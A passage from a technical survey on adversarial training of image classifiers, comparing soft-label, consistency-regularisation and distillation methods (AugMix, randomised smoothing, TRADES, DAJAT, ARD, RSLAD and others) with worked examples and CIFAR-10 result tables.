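| Cross-entropy on clean and altered images | 2.6 | 30.3 |
| TRADES loss, cross-entropy search | 31.0 | 61.4 |
| TRADES loss, KL search | 55.4 | 59.4 |

Soft labels prevented the collapse, whether they came from past predictions or from the clean prediction in TRADES. The theorem is consistent with the direction of the change, but a reduction of at most 10% in a worst-case constant is unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 29%. Self-adaptive training also reweights the images, so the labels may not be the only cause of the improvement.

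The rest of the theory fits the results less well. Zhong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to sudden jumps in the gradient, which occur when a small change in the weights changes which pixels the search selects. Their bound on these jumps does not depend on the label. The bound improves when the loss includes clean images, but that change alone raised robust accuracy only to 2.6%. Soft labels probably help in ways the theorem does not capture, for instance by reducing how much the loss rewards fitting each one-step attack with full confidence.

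Adding random noise to the training images brought the robust accuracy of the TRADES version with a cross-entropy search to 63.0%. Training took 50 minutes, while plain 20-step TRADES took five and a half hours and reached 61.7%. But the faster-trained network had much lower clean accuracy, at 82.5% against 89.8%. When Zhong and colleagues added the same soft labels and noise to 20-step TRADES, robust accuracy reached 65.5% and clean accuracy fell to 82.2%, so the loss of clean accuracy comes mainly from these additions rather than the shorter search.

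## Averaging predictions over perturbed or transformed copies of an input

Temporal ensembling averages a network's predictions from different epochs. One can also average its predictions for several copies of an image within a single training step, and train each prediction towards the mean. The copies may differ by random noise, an adversarial perturbation, or a transformation that should not change the class, such as a crop or a colour shift. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph and 0.4 for its mirror image, its prediction depends partly on which way the cat faces. Averaging reduces that dependence, so the mean can serve as a soft target for both copies.

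### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Let p₁ to p_n be the predictions for n copies and m their mean. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of the predictions from the mean:

JS = (1/n) Σ_k KL(p_k||m)

Take the predictions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), whose mean is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The two KL divergences are

0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.25) = 0.072

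0.4 log(0.4/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.25) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.25) = 0.054

and their average is 0.063. The order of the copies makes no difference, and the divergence is zero only when all the predictions agree.

Letting gradients flow through the target, the mean prediction m, makes no difference here, unlike in TRADES. The derivative of the average KL divergence with respect to each entry of m is −(1/n) Σ_k p_k,i/m_i, which is −1 for every class. The entries of m always add up to 1, so any changes to them sum to zero and their effects on the loss cancel. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore gives the same gradients as pulling each prediction towards a fixed mean.

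The gradient on the logits of copy k is (1/n) p_i(log(p_i/m_i) − KL(p_k||m)). In the example, this gives (0.033, 0.016, −0.049) for the first copy and (−0.055, −0.028, 0.083) for the second. If the first class is correct, a training step improves the second prediction and makes the first one worse. The divergence does not use the labels, so it must always be combined with a classification loss.

Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit. Each entry of m is at least p_k,i/n, so log(p_k,i/m_i) never exceeds log n, which is 0.69 for two copies and 1.10 for three. A single bad prediction therefore cannot dominate the loss, but the loss also does little to correct it. For the clean prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and a confidently wrong prediction on the altered copy (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), the gradient on the altered copy's logits is only about (−0.003, 0.005, −0.001).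 KL divergence with the clean prediction as its first argument gave (−0.98, 0.99, −0.01).

### Clean augmented copies in AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, used this loss to help classifiers cope with ordinary image corruption such as noise, blur and snow. Each training step works as follows:

1. Build three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colour levels.
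2. Apply the chains to the image, blend the three results with random weights, and blend that mixture with the original.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 to get a second altered copy.
4. Minimise cross-entropy on the original image plus λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for the original and the two copies.

The label is applied directly only to the prediction for the original image, and it influences the predictions for the altered copies through the mean prediction. Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing two predictions worked less well than comparing three, and that adding a fourth helped only marginally.

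They tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption, none of which appeared in training.

| Training | Error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 26.9 |
| Random chains | 17.0 |
| Random chains, with Jensen–Shannon loss | 14.7 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 |
| Blended chains, with Jensen–Shannon loss | 11.2 |

The transformations account for 13.8 of the 15.7 points of improvement and the consistency loss for the other 1.9. The question of how much the loss adds when the network is already trained on the transformed images also applies to the later work on adversarial training.

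AugMix does not search for worst-case perturbations, and robustness to corruption is a different problem from robustness to attack. On the same corruption test, an adversarially trained Wide ResNet had an error of 26.2%, barely lower than that of the network trained with crops and flips.

### Averages over Gaussian noise

Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, averaged predictions over noisy copies of an input. They wanted certified robustness, a guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the answer. The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer.

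If the network gives that answer on a share p of the noisy copies, no change smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean length can alter the smoothed prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 0.5, for example, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and p = 0.99 gives 1.16. The radius depends only on how often the network gives the same answer, not on how confident it is each time. A network that puts 0.4 on the right class and 0.3 on each of two others would earn the largest possible radius if it did so for every noisy copy.

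This makes consistency a natural training goal. With m now the mean prediction over noise, the loss in Jeong and Shin's final version is the ordinary cross-entropy on noisy copies plus

λ · average of KL(m||p_k) + η · H(m)

The mean is the first argument of this KL divergence, whereas it is the second in Jensen–Shannon. The last term, the entropy of the mean, penalizes near-uniform predictions. Without it, the network can satisfy the consistency term by giving every class the same probability, and Jeong and Shin saw predictions drift that way when λ was large. For the two predictions in the example above, the average KL divergence is 0.071 and the entropy of the mean is 1.04, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes.

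If λ = η, the two terms add up to λ times the cross-entropy between the mean and each prediction, the form used in the first version of the paper. The final version fixes η at 0.5 in most experiments and varies λ. Two noisy copies per image are enough, but one is too few because the mean would equal the only prediction. Gradients must also flow through the mean here, or the entropy term would have no effect.

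These are the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5. The average radius counts a misclassified image as zero.

| Training | Average certified radius | Accuracy at radius 0 (%) | Accuracy at radius 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.525 | 65.7 | 22.0 |
| Gaussian noise plus consistency, λ = 10 | 0.720 | 64.3 | 36.2 |
| SmoothAdv, tuned | 0.717 | 53.1 | 37.2 |
| Stability training | 0.521 | 60.6 | 23.9 |

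SmoothAdv runs adversarial training on the smoothed classifier. Consistency training matched its average radius with much higher accuracy at radius 0, and took 8.7 hours, compared with 23.1 for SmoothAdv and 4.6 for training with noise alone. On ImageNet, consistency training's average radius was close to SmoothAdv's at σ = 0.5 (0.822 against 0.825) but lower at σ = 1 (0.982 against 1.040). When Jeong and Shin added their consistency loss to the tuned SmoothAdv at σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, the average radius rose from 0.785 to 0.816, and accuracy at radius 0 fell from 45.6% to 41.7%.

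Stability training resembles TRADES with random noise in place of the attack, because it matches the noisy prediction to the clean one. It did no better than plain noise training, possibly because it applies the label only to clean images, while a smoothed classifier receives only noisy images at test time. This may matter more than its use of the clean prediction, rather than the mean prediction, as the target.

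A certified radius holds against every attack, apart from a small chance of sampling error, which Jeong and Shin set at 0.1% per image. Certification takes a lot of computation at test time. They used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image.

### Matching predictions after separate attacks

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, combined transformed copies with the worst-case search. They drew the transformations from AutoAugment, a collection of colour changes, distortions and other operations that an automated search had selected for ordinary training. Their version also includes crops, flips and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. For each image x with label y:

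1. Draw two random transformations, T₁ and T₂.
2. Attack T₁(x) and T₂(x) separately with ten PGD steps, giving changes δ₁ and δ₂.
3. Average the usual adversarial loss over the two attacked copies.
4. Add λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for T₁(x) + δ₁ and T₂(x) + δ₂, both at temperature τ = 0.5.

The base loss can be that of Madry-style training, TRADES or MART, and λ is 1 in most of the experiments. The adversarial search maximises only the base loss, not the consistency term, so Danskin's theorem does not apply to the full objective.

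A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. In the running example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) becomes (0.44, 0.11, 0.44), which raises the divergence from 0.063 to 0.147. Tack and colleagues sharpen the predictions because adversarially trained networks are less confident than ordinary ones. The temperature had a modest effect on accuracy under 100-step PGD, which was 56.38% at τ = 0.5, 55.79% at τ = 1 and 55.57% at τ = 5.

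They then tested whether the copies need to be attacked before the loss compares them. All four networks below are PreAct-ResNet-18s, a variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment and the Madry-style loss.

| Consistency term | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41 | 55.18 |
| Between two clean copies | 88.01 | 53.11 |
| Between one clean and one attacked copy | – | 53.20 |
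| Between two attacked copies | 86.45 | 56.38 |

Matching clean copies gave the best clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by two points. Matching attacked copies improved both measures, by 1.0 and 1.2 points. Across five training seeds, the full method's PGD accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so the gain in robust accuracy is probably real, though small.

Tack and colleagues explain the consistency term by what an attack reveals about an image. Of the attacked images that the network misclassified, 77.45% were assigned to the class that, apart from the true one, had been most probable for the clean image. For example, an attack on an image of a cat that looks a little like a dog usually makes the network predict "dog". The direction of a successful attack therefore contains information about the image beyond its label, and the consistency term encourages this information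 to match across two views of the image.

The figure is well above the 11% that a random choice among nine wrong classes would give. But any small change that crosses the nearest decision boundary would be expected to produce a similar figure, and this does not explain the control experiment. If attacks mostly reveal the runner-up class, the clean prediction already contains that information, and matching predictions on clean copies should also have improved robustness. A simpler explanation is that the consistency term reduces variation in whichever predictions it compares, so comparing predictions on attacked copies makes the network more stable on the kind of input used to test robustness.

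### How much comes from the augmentation

The headline comparisons by Tack and colleagues set their full method, with AutoAugment, against baselines that used only crops and flips. Their ablation separates the two changes, again for Madry-style training and the final checkpoint:

| Training | Accuracy under 100-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 44.86 |
| Adding Cutout | 49.95 |
| AutoAugment | 55.18 |
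| AutoAugment plus consistency | 56.38 |

Augmentation supplied 10.3 of the 11.5 points, but it would add less to a well-run baseline, because the network trained with crops and flips had overfitted by the end of training. Its best checkpoint reached 52.67%, so early stopping alone would have recovered most of the difference.

AutoAttack figures at both checkpoints give a fairer picture, though they still combine the effects of augmentation and consistency.

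| Network and base method | Best, base (%) | Best, full method (%) | Final, base (%) | Final, full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet-18, Madry-style | 47.63 | 49.05 | 40.43 | 48.57 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.32 | 49.01 | 46.32 | 47.68 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18, MART | 46.74 | 48.95 | 43.46 | 48.91 |
| WRN-34-10, Madry-style | 51.24 | 54.08 | 45.62 | 52.36 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 53.02 | 53.11 | 46.17 | 51.94 |
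| WRN-34-10, MART | 50.62 | 53.33 | 44.96 | 52.41 |

Tack and colleagues' method raised accuracy at the best checkpoint by 1.4 to 2.8 points for two of the three base methods. With TRADES, the third, it lowered that accuracy by 0.3 points on the smaller network and raised it by only 0.1 on the larger one. The drop contradicts their statement that the method improves both the best and the final accuracy throughout. TRADES already penalises disagreement between predictions, so a second consistency loss may add less.

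Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint rose in all six cases, by 1.4 to 4.9 points. TRADES benefited mainly in clean accuracy, which rose from 84.30% to 87.92% on WRN-34-10 while robustness stayed the same.

A further experiment weakens the case for the consistency term in TRADES. Without consistency, using AutoAugment throughout training left the smaller network's AutoAttack accuracy almost unchanged (46.03% against 46.32%). Using crops and flips for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment afterwards raised it to 48.50%, more than the full method achieved at the final checkpoint (47.68%). Tack and colleagues suspect that strong augmentation makes predictions under TRADES too unconfident early in training. They do not report results for consistency combined with delayed augmentation.

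In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026; not the team behind MART) independently reran Tack and colleagues' method and found smaller effects. They trained each method three times and selected the best checkpoint by ten-step PGD. Adding Tack and colleagues' method to Madry-style training raised AutoAttack accuracy on a ResNet-18 from 46.74% to 47.72%. On the larger WRN-28-10, accuracy went from 50.96% to 50.83%, which is no meaningful change given standard deviations of about 0.3 points.

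Other kinds of regularisers can have the same problem. *TASER* (2026) adds a smoothness penalty to TRADES and varies only the augmentation. Adding flips and crops to training with no augmentation raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack from 22.0% to 34.4%, and the penalty helped less as the augmentation got stronger. Gains measured with weak augmentation are therefore a poor guide to gains with a better training recipe.

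### Other divergences and a lightly altered copy

With TRADES as the base method, Tack and colleagues also tried replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

| Consistency term | Accuracy under 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.83 | 46.32 |
| Squared error | 54.32 | 47.30 |
| KL divergence | 53.58 | 43.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 55.00 | 47.68 |

KL divergence appears to help under PGD but hurt under AutoAttack. The network trained with it had an average confidence of 0.37 on clean images, while the others exceeded 0.56. Jeong and Shin had also seen predictions drift towards uniform, and used their entropy term to counter this. The comparison is not quite even, because only the Jensen–Shannon version sharpens the predictions, which raises confidence.

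An attacked version of AugMix also did worse than the two-copy method. It compared three attacked copies of each input, one with only a crop and flip and two with AutoAugment. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 52.87% at the best checkpoint and 48.08% at the final one, compared with 57.39% and 56.38% for the two-copy method. Tack and colleagues conjecture that the lightly altered copy brings back robust overfitting, although this version also lacked the sharpening.

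### Unseen attacks and training cost

Training against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel does not guarantee resistance to other threat models. Tack and colleagues tested their networks with PGD under limits not used in training. Adding the full method to Madry-style training raised accuracy from 19.23% to 23.47% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 16/255, and from 25.68% to 36.87% under a Euclidean limit of 300/255. Under a limit of 4000/255 on the sum of all pixel changes, accuracy rose from 36.85% to 50.79%.

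Most of this improvement seems to come from avoiding robust overfitting, which other methods can also do. Adversarial weight perturbation without consistency reached 36.05% and 48.37% on the last two tests. It was slightly more robust than the consistency method under AutoAttack at the original limit (49.60% against 48.57%) but had much lower clean accuracy (80.34% against 86.45%). The consistency method has a clearer advantage when data are scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, it reached 41.2% robust accuracy, compared with 34.7% for weight perturbation.

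Attacking two copies of every image doubles the compute per epoch. Tack and colleagues therefore halved the number of epochs from 200 to 100, and AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 48.57% to 48.50%. This shortened version performs far better than 200 epochs of Madry-style training, which use the same compute. But a baseline with early stopping can also stop well before epoch 200, since its robustness peaks soon after epoch 100. Compared with that baseline, the shortened version uses nearly twice the compute and gains about one point of robust accuracy and three points of clean accuracy.

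### Simple and complex copies in DAJAT

Researchers disagreed about whether strong augmentation helps adversarial training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that earlier work had concluded that no augmentation beyond random padding and cropping improves robustness. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, found the same in their TRADES-based setup, where AutoAugment alone lowered a ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11%.

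They attribute this to two opposing effects. More varied training images reduce overfitting, but they also differ from the test images, especially in pixel-level statistics such as contrast and sharpness. Attacks alter pixels, so a network may learn to resist changes to images unlike those in the test set. A small network may also lack the capacity to be robust on both kinds of images.

Their method, DAJAT (diverse augmentation-based joint adversarial training), makes one simple copy of each image with a crop and flip, and usually two complex copies with AutoAugment. Simple and complex copies share weights but use separate batch normalisation layers, and only the layers for simple copies are used at test time. Each copy has its own TRADES loss. A Jensen–Shannon term also penalises differences between the clean predictions for all the copies, so that the prediction for the simple copy can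 guide those for the complex ones.

DAJAT uses only two attack steps per copy to limit computation. To keep so few steps from causing gradient masking, it gradually raises the perturbation limit during training, perturbs the weights, and averages them over time. An epoch took 219 seconds, compared with 228 for TRADES with weight perturbation and ten attack steps.

| Training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
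|---|---|---|
| TRADES with weight perturbation and averaging, 110 epochs | 80.41 | 49.67 |
| The same, 200 epochs | 81.99 | 51.45 |
| DAJAT, 110 epochs | 85.99 | 51.48 |

Training the baseline for longer removes DAJAT's lead in robustness but not its four-point lead in clean accuracy. With 200 epochs and more attack steps, DAJAT reached 52.50% under AutoAttack. The gain in robustness was larger on ImageNette, a small ten-class subset of ImageNet, where AutoAttack accuracy rose from 56.89% to 62.31% and clean accuracy from 82.03% to 86.01%. As in the experiment with a tenth of CIFAR-10, varied copies seem to help robustness most when there are few training images.

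Addepalli and colleagues removed the parts of DAJAT in turn and tested the results with GAMA, a strong gradient attack:

| Copies and settings | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One simple, two complex, no Jensen–Shannon term | 85.07 | 51.53 |
| One simple, two complex | 85.99 | 51.71 |
| One simple, three complex, no Jensen–Shannon term | 85.31 | 51.67 |
| One simple, three complex | 86.67 | 51.81 |
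| One simple, three complex, shared normalisation | 86.68 | 43.57 |
| The same, no Jensen–Shannon term | 75.64 | 4.20 |

With separate normalisation, the consistency term adds about one point of clean accuracy and almost no robustness, but with shared normalisation it raises robust accuracy from 4.20% to 43.57%. The term can keep training from failing when the copies pull the network in different directions, but separate normalisation solves the problem better. The poor result of the attacked AugMix variant, which also mixed simple and complex copies, may have a similar cause.

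DAJAT compares clean predictions with each other, although doing so lowered robustness in Tack and colleagues' control experiment. The results probably differ because of the base loss. DAJAT uses TRADES, which already ties each attacked prediction to its clean counterpart, so making the clean predictions agree can also make the attacked ones agree. The control experiment used Madry-style training, which has no term linking clean and attacked predictions.

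### Blended images with blended targets

Wang, Ye and colleagues use a weighted mean directly as the target for a new image. They make two augmented copies of an image, x₁ and x₂, alter each within the perturbation limit, and blend the altered versions pixel by pixel with weights λ and 1 − λ. The network should predict the same blend of its two clean predictions:

target for λx₁′ + (1 − λ)x₂′ = λ f(x₁) + (1 − λ) f(x₂)

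If the clean predictions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), an equal blend of the two altered images has the target (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Tack and colleagues' loss would require the two altered copies to have the same prediction. This loss term lets their predictions differ, as long as the prediction changes evenly between them. Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that, for very small perturbations, the term penalises the second and higher derivatives of the network's output. The penalty is zero if the output changes linearly between the copies.

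Their full method also weakens the attack on training images that lie very close to the decision boundary, because they found that the strength of the attack on those images hardly affects robustness. It builds on Madry-style training, with these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-28-10, clean (%) | WRN-28-10, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
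| Madry-style | 82.92 | 46.74 | 87.49 | 50.96 |
| TRADES | 79.67 | 47.62 | 85.35 | 51.88 |
| Tack and colleagues | 83.42 | 47.72 | 86.90 | 50.83 |
| Wang, Ye and colleagues | 83.69 | 47.94 | 87.54 | 51.76 |

On the smaller network, the lead over Tack and colleagues' method is within the variation between runs. On the larger one, the lead is about 0.9 points, and the new method matches TRADES in robustness and exceeds its clean accuracy by two points. A version built on a stronger recipe with weight averaging reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack on a PreAct-ResNet-18, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for that recipe alone. The improvements are consistent but small, and part of them may come from the weaker attacks near the boundary.

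### When the mean is a poor target

Every method here assumes that the copies share a class, but a transformation can change the class. Hendrycks and colleagues show a bird whose species appears to change when an augmentation alters its colours, and a handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Suppose the network correctly predicts (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) for the original and (0.1, 0.85, 0.05) for a copy that belongs to the second class. The mean, (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), is wrong for both. On the original's first logit, the gradient of the consistency loss is +0.076 and that of the label loss is −0.1. If the consistency loss has a weight above about 1.3, a training step therefore lowers the network's confidence in its correct prediction for the original.

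Some augmentations deliberately mix images of different classes, so the copies no longer have the same label. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Addepalli and colleagues leave out the Jensen–Shannon term for both because of this label mismatch. The mismatch may also explain why adding Mixup to AugMix raised the error on corrupted images from 11.2% to 13.3%.

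A transformation can also remove evidence without changing the class. If a crop cuts away most of a cat, a good classifier should be less confident about the crop than about the full image, but a loss that enforces equal confidence penalizes this. One remedy is to soften the label according to the strength of the transformation. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel et al., 2025) describes a method that does this for random crops, giving severe crops less confident labels than mild ones. In ordinary training, the method allowed stronger cropping without overfitting, but its benefits shrink when training combines several kinds of augmentation.

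## Taking soft labels from a separate teacher model

A soft label can also come from a second network that finished training before the student began. In ordinary distillation, a small student learns to match the outputs of a larger, more accurate teacher. Adversarial training adds three choices. The teacher can be robust or standard (trained only on unaltered images). It can receive the clean image or the altered one. The search for the altered image can maximise either the student's cross-entropy with the true label or its divergence from the teacher.

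*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) first tested how much robustness a student inherits when it is trained only on clean images. The student was MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and robust accuracy was measured on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step PGD attack.

| Teacher | Teacher, robust (%) | Student, clean (%) | Student, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
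| Standard ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 93.53 | 0.0 |
| Madry-style ResNet-18 | 44.46 | 76.86 | 38.21 |
| Madry-style WRN-34-10 | 45.75 | 92.49 | 5.46 |
| TRADES WRN-34-10 | 56.61 | 85.60 | 21.69 |

The standard teacher passed on no robustness. The robust ResNet-18 passed on most of its robustness, but the two larger teachers passed on much less, although both were more robust. Matching a teacher on clean images does not determine how the student behaves on nearby images. The student of the Madry-style WRN-34-10 beat its teacher's clean accuracy by eight points, so it had not copied the teacher's behaviour. Students therefore need to be trained on altered images too, as in Melis and colleagues' distillation experiment.

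### ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD

Write T for the teacher's prediction, S for the student's, x for the clean image and x′ for the altered one. Three methods make different choices:

| Method | The search maximises | The weight update minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | CE(y, S(x′)) | α·τ²·KL(T(x)\|\|S(x′)) + (1 − α)·CE(y, S(x)) |
| RSLAD | KL(T(x)\|\|S(x′)) | α·KL(T(x)\|\|S(x′)) + (1 − α)·KL(T(x)\|\|S(x)) |
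| AdaAD | KL(T(x′)\|\|S(x′)) | KL(T(x′)\|\|S(x′)) |

In their own method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 1, which leaves only the first term of the loss. The loss then resembles the KL term in TRADES, with the teacher's prediction on the clean input in place of the student's. Because the teacher is frozen, the target cannot move towards the student's prediction on the adversarial input, and the KL term is equivalent to training on a fixed soft label. With the Madry-style ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD raised MobileNetV2's robust accuracy from 38.21% to 50.22%, above the teacher's 44.46%.

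Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, removed the true label altogether. In their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), the teacher's clean prediction drives the search and serves as the target for both images. They trained students from a TRADES WRN-34-10 with 53.08% AutoAttack accuracy. These are the results at the best checkpoint:

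| Method | ResNet-18, clean (%) | ResNet-18, AutoAttack (%) | MobileNetV2, clean (%) | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry-style | 83.38 | 45.83 | 82.48 | 46.32 |
| TRADES | 81.93 | 49.23 | 80.57 | 47.17 |
| ARD | 83.93 | 49.19 | 83.20 | 48.34 |
| RSLAD | 83.38 | 51.49 | 83.40 | 50.17 |

On ResNet-18, ARD matches TRADES in robustness, and its clean accuracy is two points higher. RSLAD is more robust than both by over two points. Part of that lead may come from the training schedule, because Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs and kept the original settings for the other methods.

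The RSLAD search has a weakness similar to the KL search in TRADES. If the teacher predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student is more confident in the correct class, at (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the gradient on the student's logits is (0.1, −0.05, −0.05). The search therefore starts by raising the correct class's logit, which makes the image easier to classify. ARD avoids this by using cross-entropy for its search.

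AdaAD, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, queries the teacher on the altered image. If an alteration makes a cat look slightly more like a dog to a robust teacher, the target can reflect this. AdaAD searches for images on which the teacher and student disagree most, so it needs gradients through the teacher at every step. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, measured 1.23 epochs per hour for AdaAD, 10.93 for RSLAD and 17.76 for ARD, so 200 epochs would take nearly seven days with AdaAD and about eleven hours with ARD. AdaAD also used almost six times as much memory.

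Lee and Chung tried all three methods with 15 robust teachers and a ResNet-18 student. For every teacher, RSLAD produced a more robust student than ARD, by an average of 2.4 points under AutoAttack, and AdaAD produced a more robust student than RSLAD, by an average of 1.5 points. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. With ARD, the student's accuracy ranged from 40.6% to 50.8% across teachers.

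Querying a robust teacher on altered images carries little risk of wrong labels. Lee and Chung tested two teachers on training images altered to fool the student, and both classified about 99% of them correctly. However, attacks on the student can easily fool a standard teacher. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022), by Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, compares RSLAD with a method that queries the teacher on altered images. With a standard teacher and little weight on the true label, the student kept some robustness under RSLAD but lost it under the other method.

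### Standard teachers and clean accuracy

A standard teacher cannot teach the student to resist attacks, but it can help recover the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. It also takes about a tenth of the compute to train that a robust teacher does.

Helper-based adversarial training (HAT), by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, starts from the idea that adversarial training pushes decision boundaries further from the data than the threat model requires. To discourage these unnecessarily wide margins, HAT keeps the TRADES loss and adds a third image, which is moved twice as far as the altered image in the same direction. The third image is labeled with the class that the standard network assigns to the altered image. If the standard network mistakes an altered image of a cat for a dog, the student learns to answer "dog" at twice the distance, while the TRADES loss still trains it to answer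 "cat" within the limit.

Learnable boundary guidance (Cui et al., 2021) trains a standard and a robust network side by side. The standard network learns from clean images and their true labels, and the robust network learns to match the standard network's clean-image logits when given adversarial versions of those images. The boundary is "learnable" because the standard network keeps changing during training.

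To reduce robust overfitting, learned smoothening (Chen and colleagues, also 2021) trains the student on the one-hot label and the predictions of a robust teacher and a standard teacher of its own architecture. It also averages the student's weights. At temperature 1, adding the three losses is equivalent to training on the weighted mean of the three targets. With weights of 0.25 on the label (1, 0, 0), 0.5 on a robust prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and 0.25 on a standard prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the combined target is about (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and nearly all of its softness comes from the robust teacher.

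A standard teacher can even replace the label completely. Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024), in *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, match the student's logits on both images to the teacher's clean logits, and also to each other. They compared this with HAT on ResNet-18, averaging three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
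|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry-style | 84.96 | 47.17 | 56.41 | 22.49 |
| TRADES | 84.09 | 50.26 | 57.23 | 23.83 |
| HAT | 85.45 | 49.68 | 58.39 | 23.78 |
| Standard teacher, no labels | 86.33 | 50.56 | 62.25 | 24.20 |

HAT has a little over one point more clean accuracy than TRADES and is slightly less robust. The label-free method gains two points of clean accuracy over TRADES on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, and is slightly more robust. These results are largely consistent with Zi and colleagues' conclusion that soft labels from standard networks cannot improve robustness, since the benefit is nearly all in clean accuracy. The weight on the teacher controls the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 increased clean accuracy from 81.12% to 87.71% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.90% to 48.97%.

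### When a more robust teacher gives a worse student

Lee and Chung found that the most robust teacher did not produce the most robust student. Four of their teachers, all from RobustBench and named here after their first authors, show this pattern. (The Chen among them is not the author of learned smoothening.) Student accuracy is the average over six distillation methods for a ResNet-18.

| Teacher | Network | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) |
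|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WRN-94-16 | 73.71 | 43.17 |
| Rebuffi | WRN-70-16 | 64.20 | 50.20 |
| Gowal | WRN-28-10 | 63.38 | 42.05 |
| Chen | WRN-34-10 | 56.94 | 51.87 |

The same student reached 46.46% with TRADES and no teacher, which is better than it did with two of these teachers. Zi and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect and attributed it to the size gap between teacher and student. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gowal teacher is the smallest of the four and produces the worst students, while the Rebuffi teacher has about seven times as many parameters and produces good ones.

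How long the teacher was trained also affects the student's robustness. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained one ResNet-18 and used two of its checkpoints as teachers for students with the same architecture. The checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy reduced robust overfitting in the student, while the final, overfitted checkpoint made it worse. Maroto and colleagues likewise found that students were most robust when the teacher's training had stopped early.

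### Images the student cannot learn

Lee and Chung (2026) trace the failure to particular training images. For each student architecture, they trained 60 models, using ten random seeds each for Madry-style training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took each model at its peak robust accuracy and attacked all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with ten steps of PGD. They call an image learnable if all 60 models classify it correctly under attack, and unlearnable if all 60 misclassify it.

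For ResNet-18, 21,899 images were learnable and 5,217 were unlearnable. MobileNetV2 had 8,979 unlearnable images, while WRN-34-10 had only 1,559. The number also depends on the perturbation limit, falling to 38 for ResNet-18 at 2/255 and rising to 7,865 at 10/255. "Unlearnable" therefore describes an image relative to a network and a threat model, not a defect in the image.

Suppose a student cannot extract the robust evidence in such an image and gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 in a two-class problem. If the teacher also gives it 0.5, the gradient on the logit is zero and the image does not update the student. If the teacher gives it 0.99, the gradient is −0.49 and stays large until the student fits the image another way, which it can only do by fitting noise specific to that image.

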